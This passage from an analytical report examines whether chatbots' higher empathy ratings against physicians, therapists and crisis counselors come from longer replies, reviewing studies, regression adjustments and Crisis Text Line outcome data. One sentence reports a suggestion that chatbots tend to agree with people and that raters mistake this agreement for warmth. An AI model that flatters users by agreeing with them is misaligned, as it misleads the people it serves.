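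The empathy score came from a single question about "the empathy or bedside manner provided", which the researchers had not validated. The raters were coauthors of the paper. Ayers and colleagues acknowledge that raters may have mistaken the extra length for empathy.

The same pattern appears with chatbots other than GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. *Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 45 people with current or past cancer rated replies to cancer questions from the same forum. Each person read ten questions, each with one reply by a physician and three by versions of Claude, a chatbot made by Anthropic. The participants were still outside raters, because other people had asked the questions. The researchers told Claude to keep to 100 words, the physicians' average,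 but its replies ran over by 52 to 92 percent.

The table gives the average length and empathy score in both studies. Each used a scale from 1 to 5.

| Questions | Writer | Average words | Average empathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health | Physicians | 52 | 2.15 |
| General health | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 211 | 3.65 |
| Cancer | Physicians | 100 | 2.01 |
| Cancer | Claude V1 | 192 | 3.35 |
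| Cancer | Claude V2 | 152 | 3.72 |
| Cancer | Claude V2 with extra prompts | 187 | 4.11 |

The physicians wrote the least and scored lowest both times. The pattern is less consistent among the chatbots, since Claude V2 wrote 40 fewer words than V1 but scored higher.

*Empathy AI in healthcare* (Muthukumar, 2025), a smaller study, links length to scores more directly. Thirty people rated how compassionate replies were in nine scenarios, such as telling a patient that the hospital has lost a blood sample. ChatGPT's and Claude's replies both averaged 4.1 out of 5, while health professionals' replies averaged 2.6. Longer replies tended to score higher, and length accounted for about 48 percent of the variation in average scores.

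### Longer replies by the same kind of writer

If raters reward length, longer replies should also score higher when physicians wrote all of them. Ayers and colleagues found that longer physician replies did score higher for both empathy and quality. The chatbot won 78.6 percent of evaluations overall, but 71.4 percent against physician replies above the median length and 62.0 percent against the longest quarter. It must therefore have won about 86 percent against the shorter half.

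This trend is the study's best evidence for length bias, but even the longest physician replies were mostly short compared with the chatbot's. The longest quarter of the physicians' replies started at about 62 words, while three quarters of the chatbot's had at least 168. We therefore can't tell whether the chatbot would still have been rated higher if the physicians had written 200-word replies.

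The physicians also decided how much to write. A physician who felt sorry for the patient, or who knew the condition well, may have written a reply that was both longer and better. Readers could then prefer the longer replies even if they didn't care about length.

Ayers and colleagues report correlations between quality and empathy (0.59 for physicians and 0.32 for the chatbot), but not between length and score.

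The cancer study has a fuller analysis. In the supplement to their article, Chen and colleagues estimate how the empathy score changed with word count, separately for each kind of writer. An extra 100 words went with 0.51 more points for Claude V1 and 0.69 for Claude V2 with extra prompts. The estimates were 0.21 for plain Claude V2 and 0.06 for physicians, both small enough to be due to chance. Word count explained between 1 and 13 percent of the variation in scores, depending on the writer. (The article itself summarizes the results differently. It describes an association for physicians and Claude V1, but none for either version of Claude V2.)

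These estimates are too small to explain the whole gap. Claude's replies were 53 to 93 words longer than the physicians' on average. Even at the highest estimated rate, 0.69 points per 100 words, the extra words would add only about 0.4 to 0.6 points, while Claude led by 1.3 to 2.1. The calculation is rough because it assumes every extra word adds the same amount, and the true rate could be higher than the estimate.

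Extra words may matter most when a reply is very short. A quarter of the physician replies in the study by Ayers and colleagues had 17 words or fewer, which is hardly enough to answer a medical question and show concern. Going from 15 words to 60 could make a large difference to the score, while going from 150 to 200 might make almost none. This might also explain why Chen and colleagues' two accounts of the physicians are inconsistent. The physicians' replies varied widely in length, and a few very long ones could have flattened the estimated line even if length mattered among the shorter ones.

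If a few missing words lower ratings most when a message is short, length bias would be a particular problem for crisis counselors. Their messages on Crisis Text Line are typically about half as long as the average physician reply in the study by Ayers and colleagues, so an outside rater who scored one such message on its own might penalize it more for missing words.

### How extra words could raise a score

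A longer reply is more likely to include something that a rater is looking for. Suppose raters give credit if at least one sentence validates the person's feelings, and each sentence independently has a 15 percent chance of doing so. A three-sentence reply would get the credit 39 percent of the time and a twelve-sentence reply 86 percent of the time, even though their sentences are equally good on average. The longer reply may also contain more wrong guesses about the person's life, but outside raters usually can't spot them.

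Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, examined 65 pairs of replies from Ayers and colleagues' study. Eleven research assistants, who didn't know that a chatbot had written any of the replies, scored them for 13 features. The chatbot's replies scored higher on ten, including validation, reassurance, active listening and praise for seeking help. The raters were told to consider how often a feature appeared as well as how strongly, so a longer reply could score higher on many features at once.

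In the same study, 1,454 people recruited online each read one question and one reply, and imagined that they were the patient. They gave the chatbot's replies an average of 3.25 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. This 0.65-point gap is less than half the 1.5 points that Ayers and colleagues found, but the chatbot's lead didn't depend on using coauthors as raters.

Ruben and colleagues left out replies that asked the patient for more information, because these implied that the conversation would continue. Only 12 of the original 195 exchanges had such a reply. Leaving them out was sensible for a study of single replies, but it removed the physician replies most like a crisis counselor's turn.

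Longer replies may deserve their higher scores, because the extra sentences can contain real validation. But the scores are inflated if raters also give credit for repetition, such as a third assurance that the person's worry is understandable.

Writers can also score higher if they know what raters are looking for. Chen and colleagues told their participants that empathy meant sharing another person's feelings and representing their mental states and perspective. The extra prompts for Claude V2 contained almost the same definition and asked for a reply high in both kinds of empathy. Those replies got the best score in the study, 4.11. The physicians had posted their answers on Reddit without these instructions.

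The highest-scoring reply in Muthukumar's study shows how many things a longer text can offer. Claude was answering a patient frustrated by a long wait in an emergency department. It apologized, explained the delay, offered a blanket, water and snacks, and promised to keep the patient and their family informed. Hospital staff would need time to follow through on each offer, but a chatbot in a rating study only has to add a few words, and nobody checks whether the offers are kept.

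Readers may also see length as a sign of effort. Of the features that Ruben and colleagues coded, how hurried a reply seemed differed most. On a scale from 1 to 3, the physicians averaged 2.42 and the chatbot 1.11. A very short reply will often look hurried. The physicians may well have been in a hurry, but a counselor who deliberately asks one short question could give the same impression.

Ruben and colleagues' results nevertheless suggest that credit for effort explains little of the gap. They told some participants that a physician had written the reply and others that a chatbot had, regardless of who really had. The chatbot's replies led by 1.07 points among participants who believed they were reading a physician, and still led by 0.97 among those who believed they were reading a chatbot and had little reason to credit it with effort. (The chatbot's overall average of 3.25 is lower than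 its average under either label, so the published figures can't all describe the same set of ratings.)

Labels narrowed the gap much more in the third Toronto experiment than in Ruben and colleagues' study, perhaps because seeing both replies side by side made the Toronto participants pay more attention to the author. Ruben and colleagues showed each participant only one reply, and the label lowered scores by about the same amount whoever had really written it.

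Polished writing could raise scores too. Clear structure and complete sentences make a reply easier to read, and raters may then score it higher on empathy. Few people would call good organization empathy, although a frightened patient might appreciate a clear list of steps. In Ruben and colleagues' study, physicians' replies got higher empathy scores when they were better organized and encouraged follow-up. The chatbot's replies didn't show this pattern, perhaps because nearly all of them were well organized.

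One example from Ayers and colleagues shows how organization and tone can outweigh information. Someone had hit their head on a metal bar and asked whether they needed to see a doctor. The physician listed warning signs, such as vomiting and confusion, and said to rush to the emergency room if any appeared within 24 hours. The chatbot gave a similar list inside a much longer reply. The three raters gave the physician's reply a higher score for quality, 4.67 against 4.33, but all of them preferred the chatbot's. The chatbot's reply scored 4.67 for empathy and the physician's scored 2.33.

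*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* (Saha, Jain and colleagues, 2025) measured the text of replies instead of asking people to rate their compassion. It compared replies by GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model, with 138,758 replies that members of Reddit communities had written to posts about mental health. The model's replies were longer, more formal and more repetitive. They scored 19 percent higher on an automated measure of empathy, but they were also more similar to one another than the human replies were, and a closer reading of 50 posts found that only community members asked clarifying questions. Longer texts tend to repeat more words, so the repetition is only weak evidence that the model was padding its replies.

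Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues made a similar comparison on r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts, in *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025). GPT-4o's replies were better structured and closer in meaning to the original posts than the community's replies, but also more formal and complex. Two psychologists among the coauthors reviewed the model's replies and found them lacking in personal and deeply empathetic support. Their opinion suggests that a well-written reply can still be poor support, though we can't tell from it how outside raters would have scored the same replies or how much length would have mattered.

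*Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots* (Burns, Bice and colleagues, 2026) also studied the text itself, using 100 health questions that physicians had answered on a telehealth website. Such comparisons can show what chatbots write more of, but not whether raters score longer responses higher.

### Why a longer reply can win for other reasons

Chatbots write longer replies than humans and score higher, but the same pattern would appear if chatbots were better at expressing sympathy and length had no effect. Suppose three human replies of 40, 50 and 60 words all score 2.6, and three chatbot replies of 140, 150 and 160 words all score 4.1. Within each group, length makes no difference. A line fitted through all six points would still rise by almost 1.5 points per 100 words, and length would appear to explain 97 percent of the variation in scores.

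Muthukumar's 48 percent has the same weakness, because the analysis pooled human and chatbot replies. Comparing the nine scenarios is more informative. In six, the chatbots' replies averaged between 433 and 625 characters longer than the human reply and were rated about 1.6 points higher. In two others, they were only 65 and 113 characters longer, about 10 to 20 words, and were still rated 1.3 and 1.2 points higher. The chatbots' lead was somewhat larger when the difference in length was larger, but most of it remained when the replies were close in length.

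That comparison rests on only two scenarios with replies of similar length, and the published table gives the lead in one of them as zero, although the paper's scores put it at 1.3. The table also gives a difference of 37 characters for the ninth scenario, but Claude's printed reply is more than 200 characters longer than the human one. ChatGPT's reply would have had to be only a few words long to bring the average down that far, which is hard to believe of a reply that scored 4.3.

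Each scenario also had only one human reply, so a single curt writer could have a large effect. The lowest-scoring reply was short, but it was also offhand and untrue. It told a patient whose blood sample had been lost that the sample had clotted, and it ended with "Sorry about that."

A short reply can still express sympathy. In another exchange from Ayers and colleagues' study, someone had splashed bleach in their eye and was afraid of going blind. The physician's 29-word reply said that the person would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave a number for poison control. The chatbot began with a 12-word sentence saying it was sorry to hear what had happened. The physician could have added that sentence and still written only about 40 words. The physician's reply lacked both sympathy and length, so we can't tell from the rating which mattered more.

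Raters don't always prefer longer replies. In Ayers and colleagues' study, two of the three raters preferred a physician's reply of fewer than 50 words about a lingering cough to the chatbot's much longer one. The physician suggested a particular medicine and raised the possibility of mild asthma, while the chatbot gave general advice about fluids, humidifiers and hygiene. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medication, concluded that physicians outperformed ChatGPT even though the physicians' median reply had 77 words and ChatGPT's had 186. However, the evaluators recognized nearly all of ChatGPT's replies, so their opinion of AI may have offset any preference for length.

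These results make the strongest version of the argument hard to defend. In July 2026, the business news site Quartz wrote of Ayers and colleagues' study that "the chatbot's advantage came from the length of its responses." As evidence, the article cites the two word counts, which it calls medians although they are averages. It adds that doctors wrote short replies because they had other patients to see. That may be true, but it doesn't show why the raters preferred the chatbot.

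The Quartz article also leaves out the most relevant result. The chatbot won less often against longer physician replies, but it still won 62 percent of the time against the longest quarter of them. This supports the milder claim that length contributed to the advantage. Quartz also suggests another cause, that chatbots tend to agree with people and raters may mistake agreement for warmth. That would not require long replies, since a chatbot can agree with someone in a single sentence.

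## What comparisons at equal length show

In most of the studies so far, the chatbot wrote more than the humans did. Comparisons at equal length measure how much of the chatbot's lead in compassion ratings remains without that difference.

### Four ways to hold length constant

One way to control for length is to compare only chatbot and human replies with about the same number of words. Nobody has to change how they write, but the matched replies may not be typical. If a chatbot usually writes 200 words and physicians usually write 50, the only matches will be unusually short chatbot replies and unusually long physician replies. Ayers and colleagues did a partial version of this when they looked separately at the longest quarter of the physicians' replies.

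Researchers can also tell counselors and chatbots how much to write. This works if the writers comply, but chatbots often don't. Chen and colleagues found that Claude overran its limit by at least half. A required length also changes the task. A counselor who has to fill 150 words will probably include things they would normally save for later turns, and a chatbot limited to 30 words has to leave out most of what it would normally write.

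In a statistical adjustment, researchers don't limit the length of replies. They count the words and estimate what the gap in ratings would have been if the replies had been equally long.

Finally, researchers can keep the author fixed and vary the length, for instance by asking one chatbot for a long and a short reply to each message. Any difference in the ratings then can't be due to one author being human and the other a chatbot. But the content changes with the length, since a chatbot usually shortens a reply by leaving something out. To find out how far the chatbot leads at equal length, researchers also need human replies about as long as one of the versions.

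### A worked adjustment

The usual statistical method is regression, which fits an equation to all the scores at once. The simplest version is:

score = *a* + *b*(chatbot) + *c*(words) + error

Here "chatbot" is 1 if a chatbot wrote the reply and 0 if a human did, and "words" is the length of the reply. The number *c* is the expected change in score for each additional word, among replies by the same kind of writer. The number *b* is the adjusted gap, the expected difference in score between a chatbot reply and a human reply of the same length. The constant *a* sets the general level of the scores, and the error is the difference between a reply's actual score and the score the equation predicts.

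If researchers fit the equation by least squares, the standard method, the raw gap splits exactly into two parts:

raw gap = *b* + *c* × (average chatbot words − average human words)

The share of the gap that the equation attributes to length is then:

share = 1 − (adjusted gap / raw gap)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that human replies average 100 words and score 3.4, while chatbot replies average 200 words and score 4.0. Among replies by the same kind of writer, those that are 100 words longer score 0.2 points higher on average, so *c* is 0.002 points per word. The chatbot's 100 extra words account for 0.2 of the 0.6-point gap, which leaves an adjusted gap of 0.4. The share attributed to length is 1 − (0.4 / 0.6), or one third.

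This share can be negative or exceed 100 percent. It would be negative if chatbots wrote less than humans and longer replies scored higher, because the adjustment would then widen the gap. It would exceed 100 percent if humans would score higher than chatbots at equal length.

### How the adjustment can mislead

The calculation gives the same result whether length is a confounder or a mediator. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that raters care only about how many of a person's feelings a reply acknowledges. Each acknowledgment takes 20 words and adds 0.1 points, and chatbots make five more per reply than humans do. Chatbot replies are then 100 words longer and score 0.5 points higher. If nothing else affects length, each word appears to add 0.005 points, the adjusted gap is zero, and the share attributed to length is 100 percent. But a human who added 100 words without acknowledging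 any more feelings would score no higher.

The same figures would appear if raters simply liked long replies. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to change the replies, for example by adding text that contains no acknowledgment and checking whether the scores rise.

The adjustment is also unreliable when chatbot and human lengths barely overlap, which may have been a problem for Bergner and colleagues. Suppose human replies have 40 to 60 words and chatbot replies 190 to 210, with a raw gap of 0.6 points. The regression estimates the effect of each extra word from replies that differ by at most 20 words within each group, then applies it to the 150-word difference between the groups. If the estimate is 0.002 points per word, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.006, the adjusted gap is 0.3 points but could plausibly be anywhere from −0.3 to 0.9, so length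 could account for none of the raw gap or more than all of it.

Even with good overlap, the simple equation assumes that an extra word goes with the same rise in score whoever writes it. Chen and colleagues' estimates suggest that the rise was bigger for the best-rated version of Claude than for physicians. Claude's extra length accounts for 29 percent of its lead at Claude's rate, leaving about 1.5 points, and 2 percent at the physicians' rate, leaving about 2.05.

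### The same average length, different scores

Gueorguieva and colleagues avoided most of these problems because one of their chatbots happened to write as much as the humans. For their first study, they hired 27 freelancers with at least a bachelor's degree in psychology or a related field. The freelancers wrote 290 replies to Reddit posts about relationships, family, work or school, travel and mental health. The researchers asked them to write as a close friend would, to give the best empathic reply they could, and not to worry about length.

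Three language models answered the same posts. They were instructed to act as a peer supporter and write 100 to 150 words. GPT-4 Turbo often exceeded the limit and averaged 234 words, the same as the freelancers.

The researchers then recruited 500 people to rate how empathic the replies were, from 1 to 5. Each person read four to eight replies and the posts being answered, without knowing who had written the replies. The table gives the results. The standard deviation shows how much the length varied between replies, and the last column gives the number of tactics in each reply.

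| Writer | Average words | Standard deviation | Average empathy score | Average number of tactics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | 234 | 141 | 3.71 | 12.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 114 | 4.18 | 15.9 |
| Llama 3.1 | 147 | 34 | 4.14 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5 | 166 | 36 | 4.20 | 10.9 |

GPT-4 Turbo led by 0.47 points with no difference in average word count, so adjusting for length leaves its lead unchanged, whatever the effect of each extra word (*c*). Llama led by 0.43 points with 87 fewer words. If extra words raise scores, its lead at equal length would be larger, about 0.6 points at the invented rate of 0.2 points per 100 words. Length could explain Llama's lead only if raters preferred shorter replies, which is the opposite of length bias.

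Length could still affect scores when two groups have the same average length, because replies in one group may vary more. Two replies of 34 and 434 words have the same average as two replies of 234. If very short replies lose a lot of points and very long ones gain few, the uneven pair will score lower. The freelancers' replies varied more in length than the models', and the paper reports no adjustment for the length of individual replies. But GPT-4 Turbo's replies varied almost as much as the freelancers', and it scored about the same as Llama and Qwen. If variation in length mattered much, GPT-4 Turbo should have scored clearly below the other two models.

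The leads were moderate, with Cohen's *d* between 0.37 and 0.45. They may be slightly too small, since some freelancers may have used a chatbot, which would probably have raised the human average. The researchers discarded a few replies with obvious signs of chatbot use but couldn't rule it out for the rest.

This is good evidence that people with some psychological training score lower than chatbots even when their replies are as long. It is weaker evidence about crisis counselors, because the researchers did not recruit any. The freelancers had no reason to expect an answer to what they wrote, and their average reply was about eight times as long as a typical counselor message on Crisis Text Line.

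### A template that raters may like

If length doesn't explain these gaps, the way the models arrange their replies might. Gueorguieva and colleagues' ten tactics are:

- expressing an emotional reaction, such as "I'm so sorry"
- empowerment, which means praising the person's strength or worth
- validation
- information
- paraphrasing
- reappraisal, which means suggesting another way to see the situation
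- self-disclosure, or sharing a similar experience
- advice
- assistance, or offering to help personally
- questioning

Three people labelled phrases in the replies with these tactics and counted consecutive phrases with the same tactic as one. A count of 12 means the writer changed tactics 11 times.

Dividing average words by average tactics gives about 19 words per tactic for the freelancers and 14 or 15 for the models, so the models used more tactics per word. But the freelancers used more tactics per reply than Llama or Qwen, and about as many different ones as any of the models. The number of tactics explains the scores no better than the number of words does.

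The models' replies stood out more for the order of their tactics. The researchers gave each tactic a letter, so that each reply became a string of letters, and searched for patterns that fitted as many strings as possible. Their pattern for the start of a reply is:

X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+

A question mark marks an optional item, and a plus sign means one or more items from the bracketed set, in any order. The reply may open with an emotional reaction (X). It then paraphrases and validates (P and V), may add another emotional reaction or some empowerment (E), and then gives advice, information and more paraphrasing (A, I and P). This opening matched 88 to 92 percent of the models' replies and 61 percent of the freelancers'.

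The full template then alternates between reassurance and advice. It matched 83 to 90 percent of the models' replies, depending on the model, and 40 percent of the freelancers'. In the model replies it matched, it covered 85 to 92 percent of the tactics. The 200-word reply to the man who lost his job follows much the same pattern.

Because the researchers had built the template from these replies, they tested it on replies to 1,000 other posts by newer versions of the models. It fitted between 60 and 83 percent of them, but only 6 percent of the human replies, which were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words. Many of those commenters wrote about their own lives, which the template does not include. A language model labelled the replies in this test, and it agreed only moderately well with the human labels from the first study.

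The template is a plausible alternative to length as an explanation for the models' higher scores. A reply that starts by acknowledging what happened may make the person seem understood, and the advice that follows may then seem kinder. Because the models used the template and scored well, Gueorguieva and colleagues infer that people like it. They do not report whether the roughly 117 freelancer replies that fitted the template scored higher than the other freelancer replies. If those replies scored about 4.2, the template could explain the models' lead, but if they scored 3.7, something else would have to explain it, such as the wording.

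The tactics that the models avoided might also matter. Besides rarely asking questions, they never disclosed experiences of their own, while the freelancers did so in 17 percent of their replies. According to the paper, the models also rarely offered personal help. (It gives Llama and Qwen the same percentages for offers of help as for questions, so one set of figures may be a copying error.)

Nobody answers the questions in these studies, so a question may raise a reply's compassion rating less than a validating sentence of the same length. Asking questions would then lower counselors' ratings however long their replies are. The researchers did not compare replies with and without questions, so the ratings are not evidence either way.

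*A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that chatbots said something positive about what the client was doing or saying 2.3 times per interaction, compared with 0.8 times for therapists. Chatbots expressed sympathy more often too, 3.3 times compared with 2.1, but that difference could be due to chance. These counts cover whole interactions, so they may partly reflect how much each side wrote.

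### Therapists who knew they were competing

In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (Hatch, Goodman and colleagues, 2025), thirteen experts, most of them clinical psychologists, answered short scenarios about couples in therapy. They had more reason to try hard than most human writers in this field, because they knew the researchers would compare their answers with ChatGPT's, and they had a month to write them. For each of the 18 scenarios, other experts in the group voted for the best human answer, and the research team voted for ChatGPT's best.

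A panel of 830 people then read one of the two winning answers to each scenario. They rated how well it fitted the "common factors", features such as empathy and a good working relationship that, according to one theory, successful therapies share. ChatGPT's answers generally scored higher. This makes it harder to argue that chatbots score higher only because professionals make little effort, although ChatGPT had an unusually detailed prompt that defined the qualities it should show.

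Hatch and colleagues set no length limit for the therapists or ChatGPT, to make the comparison closer to real practice. Lifeboat Foundation's *AI vs. Human Therapists*, a summary of the study, reports that ChatGPT's answers were generally longer and contained more nouns and adjectives, which gave more context.

Hatch and colleagues suggest that the kinds of words and the emotional tone of the answers may explain the difference in ratings. But longer answers tend to contain more nouns and adjectives. A 200-word answer usually has about twice as many nouns as a 100-word answer in the same style. To show that descriptive writing matters apart from length, researchers need to compare nouns per 100 words or adjust for word count. Hatch and colleagues mention an earlier study of thank-you messages at work in which messages written with coaching from ChatGPT had more nouns, adjectives and verbs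 even after adjusting for word count.

### Everyone gets 100 to 150 words

In *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic*, Lee, Suh and colleagues (2024) gave a human writer and three language models the same target of 100 to 150 words. The human writer, a research assistant with training in psychology, answered 15 Reddit posts about parenting, relationships and work. The writer did not know the researchers' hypotheses and was told to write whatever would best help the person feel better.

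The 193 raters saw all the replies to a post one after another, without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 5, the assistant averaged 3.41 for empathy, compared with 4.09 for both GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and 3.70 for Mistral.

These leads were measured at equal length only if the writers kept to the limit. The paper gives word counts only for its second study, in which the same models answered 120 posts with the same prompt. Only Mistral stayed within the limit in that study, averaging 137 words, while GPT-4 Turbo averaged 186 and Llama 2 averaged 219. If the models behaved the same way in the first study and the assistant followed the instructions, Mistral's lead of 0.29 points is the fairest comparison.

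Mistral's lead is less than half that of the other two, as we would expect if length explained much of the lead. But Mistral was also the smaller of the two models with a published size, and it may have written less well. In the second study, Llama 2 wrote 33 more words than GPT-4 Turbo but didn't score higher, so the scores don't follow length closely.

Lee and colleagues also asked GPT-4 Turbo for replies that showed very little understanding, within the same word limit. One reply advised someone whose coworker was heartbroken to buy her a coffee and not get too involved. These replies averaged 2.21, almost two points below the model's ordinary replies. Raters clearly don't reward length regardless of content, though the difference is so large partly because the researchers asked for bad replies.

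The study's main weakness is that one assistant wrote all the human replies. With 15 posts and 193 raters, it gives a reasonable estimate of how that assistant compares with the models, but another assistant might have scored 3.0 or 4.0.

### One chatbot, long and short

The best evidence that length matters comes from much shorter replies. In *EmPO*, Sotolar, Formanek and colleagues (2024) tried to train a small language model, Zephyr-7B, to respond with more empathy. They used short written conversations between people about emotional experiences and had the model write the listener's last reply.

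The human replies averaged 65 characters, or about 12 words, while Zephyr's averaged 152, or about 28 words. The researchers suspected that raters would favor the longer replies, so they also produced a shorter set by suggesting shorter messages in the prompt and capping the length. Those replies averaged 75 characters, or about 14 words.

Raters with a background in psychology or social work read 135 conversations and scored the last reply in each from 0 to 100 on four statements. The table shows Zephyr's lead over the humans in standard deviations (Cohen's *d*), with and without the length limit. The last column gives the share attributed to length, calculated with the formula. This share is approximate because the standard deviations may differ between versions.

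| Statement about the reply or listener | Lead without limit | Lead with limit | Share attributed to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addresses the speaker's emotional state | 0.58 | 0.14 | 76% |
| Is appropriate to the situation | 0.88 | 0.41 | 53% |
| Is completely natural in context | 0.48 | 0.15 | 69% |
| I would like to continue the conversation | 0.47 | 0.00 | 100% |

Zephyr's lead over the humans shrank by about 70 percent on average when its replies were nearly as short as theirs. Sotolar and colleagues also trained two versions of the model on the human conversations, and these wrote short replies, of 55 and 63 characters, without a length limit. Their leads over the humans were also small, from −0.01 to 0.32 standard deviations.

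Limiting the length of the chatbot's replies also changed their content. An automatic measure of specificity fell from 0.30 to 0.26 with the limit, while human replies of about the same length scored 0.30. The shorter replies also repeated each other more across conversations. Some of the drop in ratings may therefore have been a fair penalty for vaguer replies, which would make length partly a mediator. Raters found the short replies about as understandable and consistent as the long ones, so the limit probably didn't cut many of them off mid-sentence.

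The estimates are also uncertain, because most of the differences are no longer statistically significant after a correction for the many comparisons the researchers ran. Critics have questioned the quality of the human conversations. Zephyr is a small model by 2024 standards, and a better chatbot might keep more of its lead in 14-word replies.

This result is compatible with that of Gueorguieva and colleagues if extra words matter most in short replies. Going from 14 words to 28 leaves room for a second sentence, which might name the feeling or say something about what happened. A reply of 147 words already has room for all of that, and Llama's replies of that length were rated no lower than longer ones.

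Crisis counselors' messages are typically in the range where Sotolar and colleagues found that length matters, while a chatbot's usual reply is well above it. An outside rater comparing the two would typically see about 29 words from the counselor and 120 or more from the chatbot, and neither study shows how much of the difference in ratings would be due to length. A closer test would have counselors and a chatbot each write the next message in the same crisis conversations in about 30 words.

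### Changing the label and keeping the words

Some experiments keep the text constant and change only who people think wrote it. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in nine studies with 6,282 participants, reported in *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*. The participants described their own emotional situations, so they were recipients rather than outside raters. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told participants that either a human or an AI had written them.

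Participants in the study by Rubin and colleagues found replies of varying lengths more empathic and supportive when they thought a human had written them. No human wrote any of the replies, so the researchers did not measure how much higher people rate chatbots' replies than humans' at any length.

Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024) studied how heard people feel after receiving a reply written by a human or an AI and labeled as either one. According to Ovsyannikova and colleagues, the AI's replies generally seemed more supportive and responsive, but when the labels were accurate, people felt equally heard by humans and AI. Beliefs about the author can therefore cancel the chatbot's advantage even when the wording stays the same, so an advantage found at equal length in a blind test may disappear in a service that tells people they are talking to a chatbot.

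### The comparisons side by side

The table lists each study's gap in the study's own units, and a positive number means the chatbot scored higher. Cells are blank where the study gave no figure. The adjusted gap for Chen and colleagues is the estimate calculated above from their published rates.

| Study and chatbot | Human writers | Human length | Chatbot length | Raw gap | Gap at equal length |
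|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gueorguieva and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo | Freelancers with a psychology background | 234 words | 234 words | 0.47 of a point | 0.47 (equal averages) |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues, Llama 3.1 | The same freelancers | 234 words | 147 words | 0.43 | |
| Gueorguieva and colleagues, Qwen2.5 | The same freelancers | 234 words | 166 words | 0.49 | |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 | One research assistant | Target of 100–150 words | Target of 100–150 words | | 0.68 each, if all kept to the target |
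| Lee and colleagues, Mistral | The same assistant | Target of 100–150 words | Target of 100–150 words | | 0.29, if both kept to the target |
| Sotolar and colleagues, Zephyr-7B | People in recorded conversations | 65 characters | 152 characters, or 75 with a limit | 0.47 to 0.88 standard deviations | 0.00 to 0.41 standard deviations |
| Chen and colleagues, Claude V2 with extra prompts | Physicians | 100 words | 187 words | 2.10 points | 1.50 to 2.05 (estimated) |
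| Bergner and colleagues, GPT-4o | Mental health professionals | | | 1.28 points out of 7 | Main results unchanged after adjustment |
| Ayers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Physicians | 52 words | 211 words | Chatbot preferred in 78.6% of evaluations | 62.0% against the longest quarter of physician replies, which were mostly still shorter |

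## Whether longer messages help people in crisis

After a conversation, Crisis Text Line asks texters how they feel or whether the counselor helped. Researchers have used the answers to check whether texters do better with counselors who write more. On some measures they do, but even the longer messages in these comparisons are usually only a sentence or two.

### The more and less successful counselors

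Althoff and colleagues had data on 408 counselors. After 19 percent of conversations, texters answered a question about whether they felt better, the same or worse. The researchers counted "better" as a success and the other two answers as failures. They picked the 40 most successful and 40 least successful counselors from the 113 who had more than 15 answers from conversations of at least 30 messages. Success rates ranged from 66 to 86 percent in the first group and from 42 to 59 percent in the second.

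Counselors might write different amounts just because their texters have different problems. To reduce this effect, Althoff and colleagues looked at how counselors replied to the texter's first long message, which usually explains why the person is texting. They grouped opening messages with similar wording, and 4,829 of the 12,770 openings had enough close matches to belong to a group. The table compares these conversations, with lengths in tokens, the units software splits text into, which may include punctuation marks as well as words.

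| Measure | More successful counselors | Less successful counselors |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations after which the texter felt better | 70.7% | 51.7% |
| Messages in the conversation | 57.0 | 46.7 |
| Length of the texter's opening message | 12.1 | 10.7 |
| Length of the counselor's reply | 15.8 | 11.8 |
| Length of the texter's next message | 20.4 | 18.8 |
| Replies with a check question | 12.6% | 4.1% |
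| Replies that check for suicidal thoughts | 13.5% | 10.3% |
| Replies that thank the texter | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| Replies with a hedge, such as "maybe" | 41.4% | 36.8% |

The more successful counselors wrote about 30 percent more than the texter had just written, and the less successful ones about 10 percent more. Both groups wrote more relative to the texter when the opening message was short, especially the more successful counselors. Texters who opened with a short message were also less likely to feel better at the end. Althoff and colleagues treat a short opening as ambiguous, because the counselor can't yet tell what is wrong. Counselors may therefore have used some of the extra words to find out.

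The phrases in the table don't account for most of the difference in length. Assuming no reply contained more than one of them, the more successful counselors used check questions, checks for suicidal thoughts and thanks in about 16 more replies per hundred. Even if each phrase added ten words, together they would account for only 1.6 of the 4 extra tokens in the average reply.

Some of the rest may be wording that fits the texter. The more successful counselors' replies had fewer near-duplicates in the data, and Althoff and colleagues suggest that tailoring a reply takes more effort and more words. In *Experiences and Perceptions of Crisis Text Services*, an interview study of young adults with suicidal thoughts, bad experiences typically involved counselors who seemed robotic or didn't tailor their replies.

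### How much message length predicts

Althoff and colleagues also tested how well a statistical model could predict the outcome of a single conversation from its first 80 percent. They used 3,619 unsuccessful conversations and an equal number of successful ones. They measured the model's performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it scores a randomly chosen successful conversation higher than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one (0.5 for guessing).

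The researchers then added information about the counselor's messages one kind at a time. Hedges raised the AUC to 0.514, check questions to 0.546, similarity to the texter's last message to 0.553, time spent in each stage of the conversation to 0.561, and positive or negative tone to 0.590. Average message length raised it by another 0.006, to 0.596. Adding message length would therefore help the model rank about six more pairs of conversations correctly out of every 1,000.

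This figure may understate the importance of length, because the researchers added length to the model after five other features. If counselors who check their understanding also write longer messages, the earlier features already reflected some of the effect of length. But none of these features predicted much. When the researchers added the words that the counselors and texters used, the AUC rose to 0.708.

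Message length differed more between the two groups of counselors than between successful and unsuccessful conversations. Message length seems to be a habit of some counselors, whether or not a conversation is going well. To learn whether this habit helps texters, we need to compare counselors whose texters were equally easy to help.

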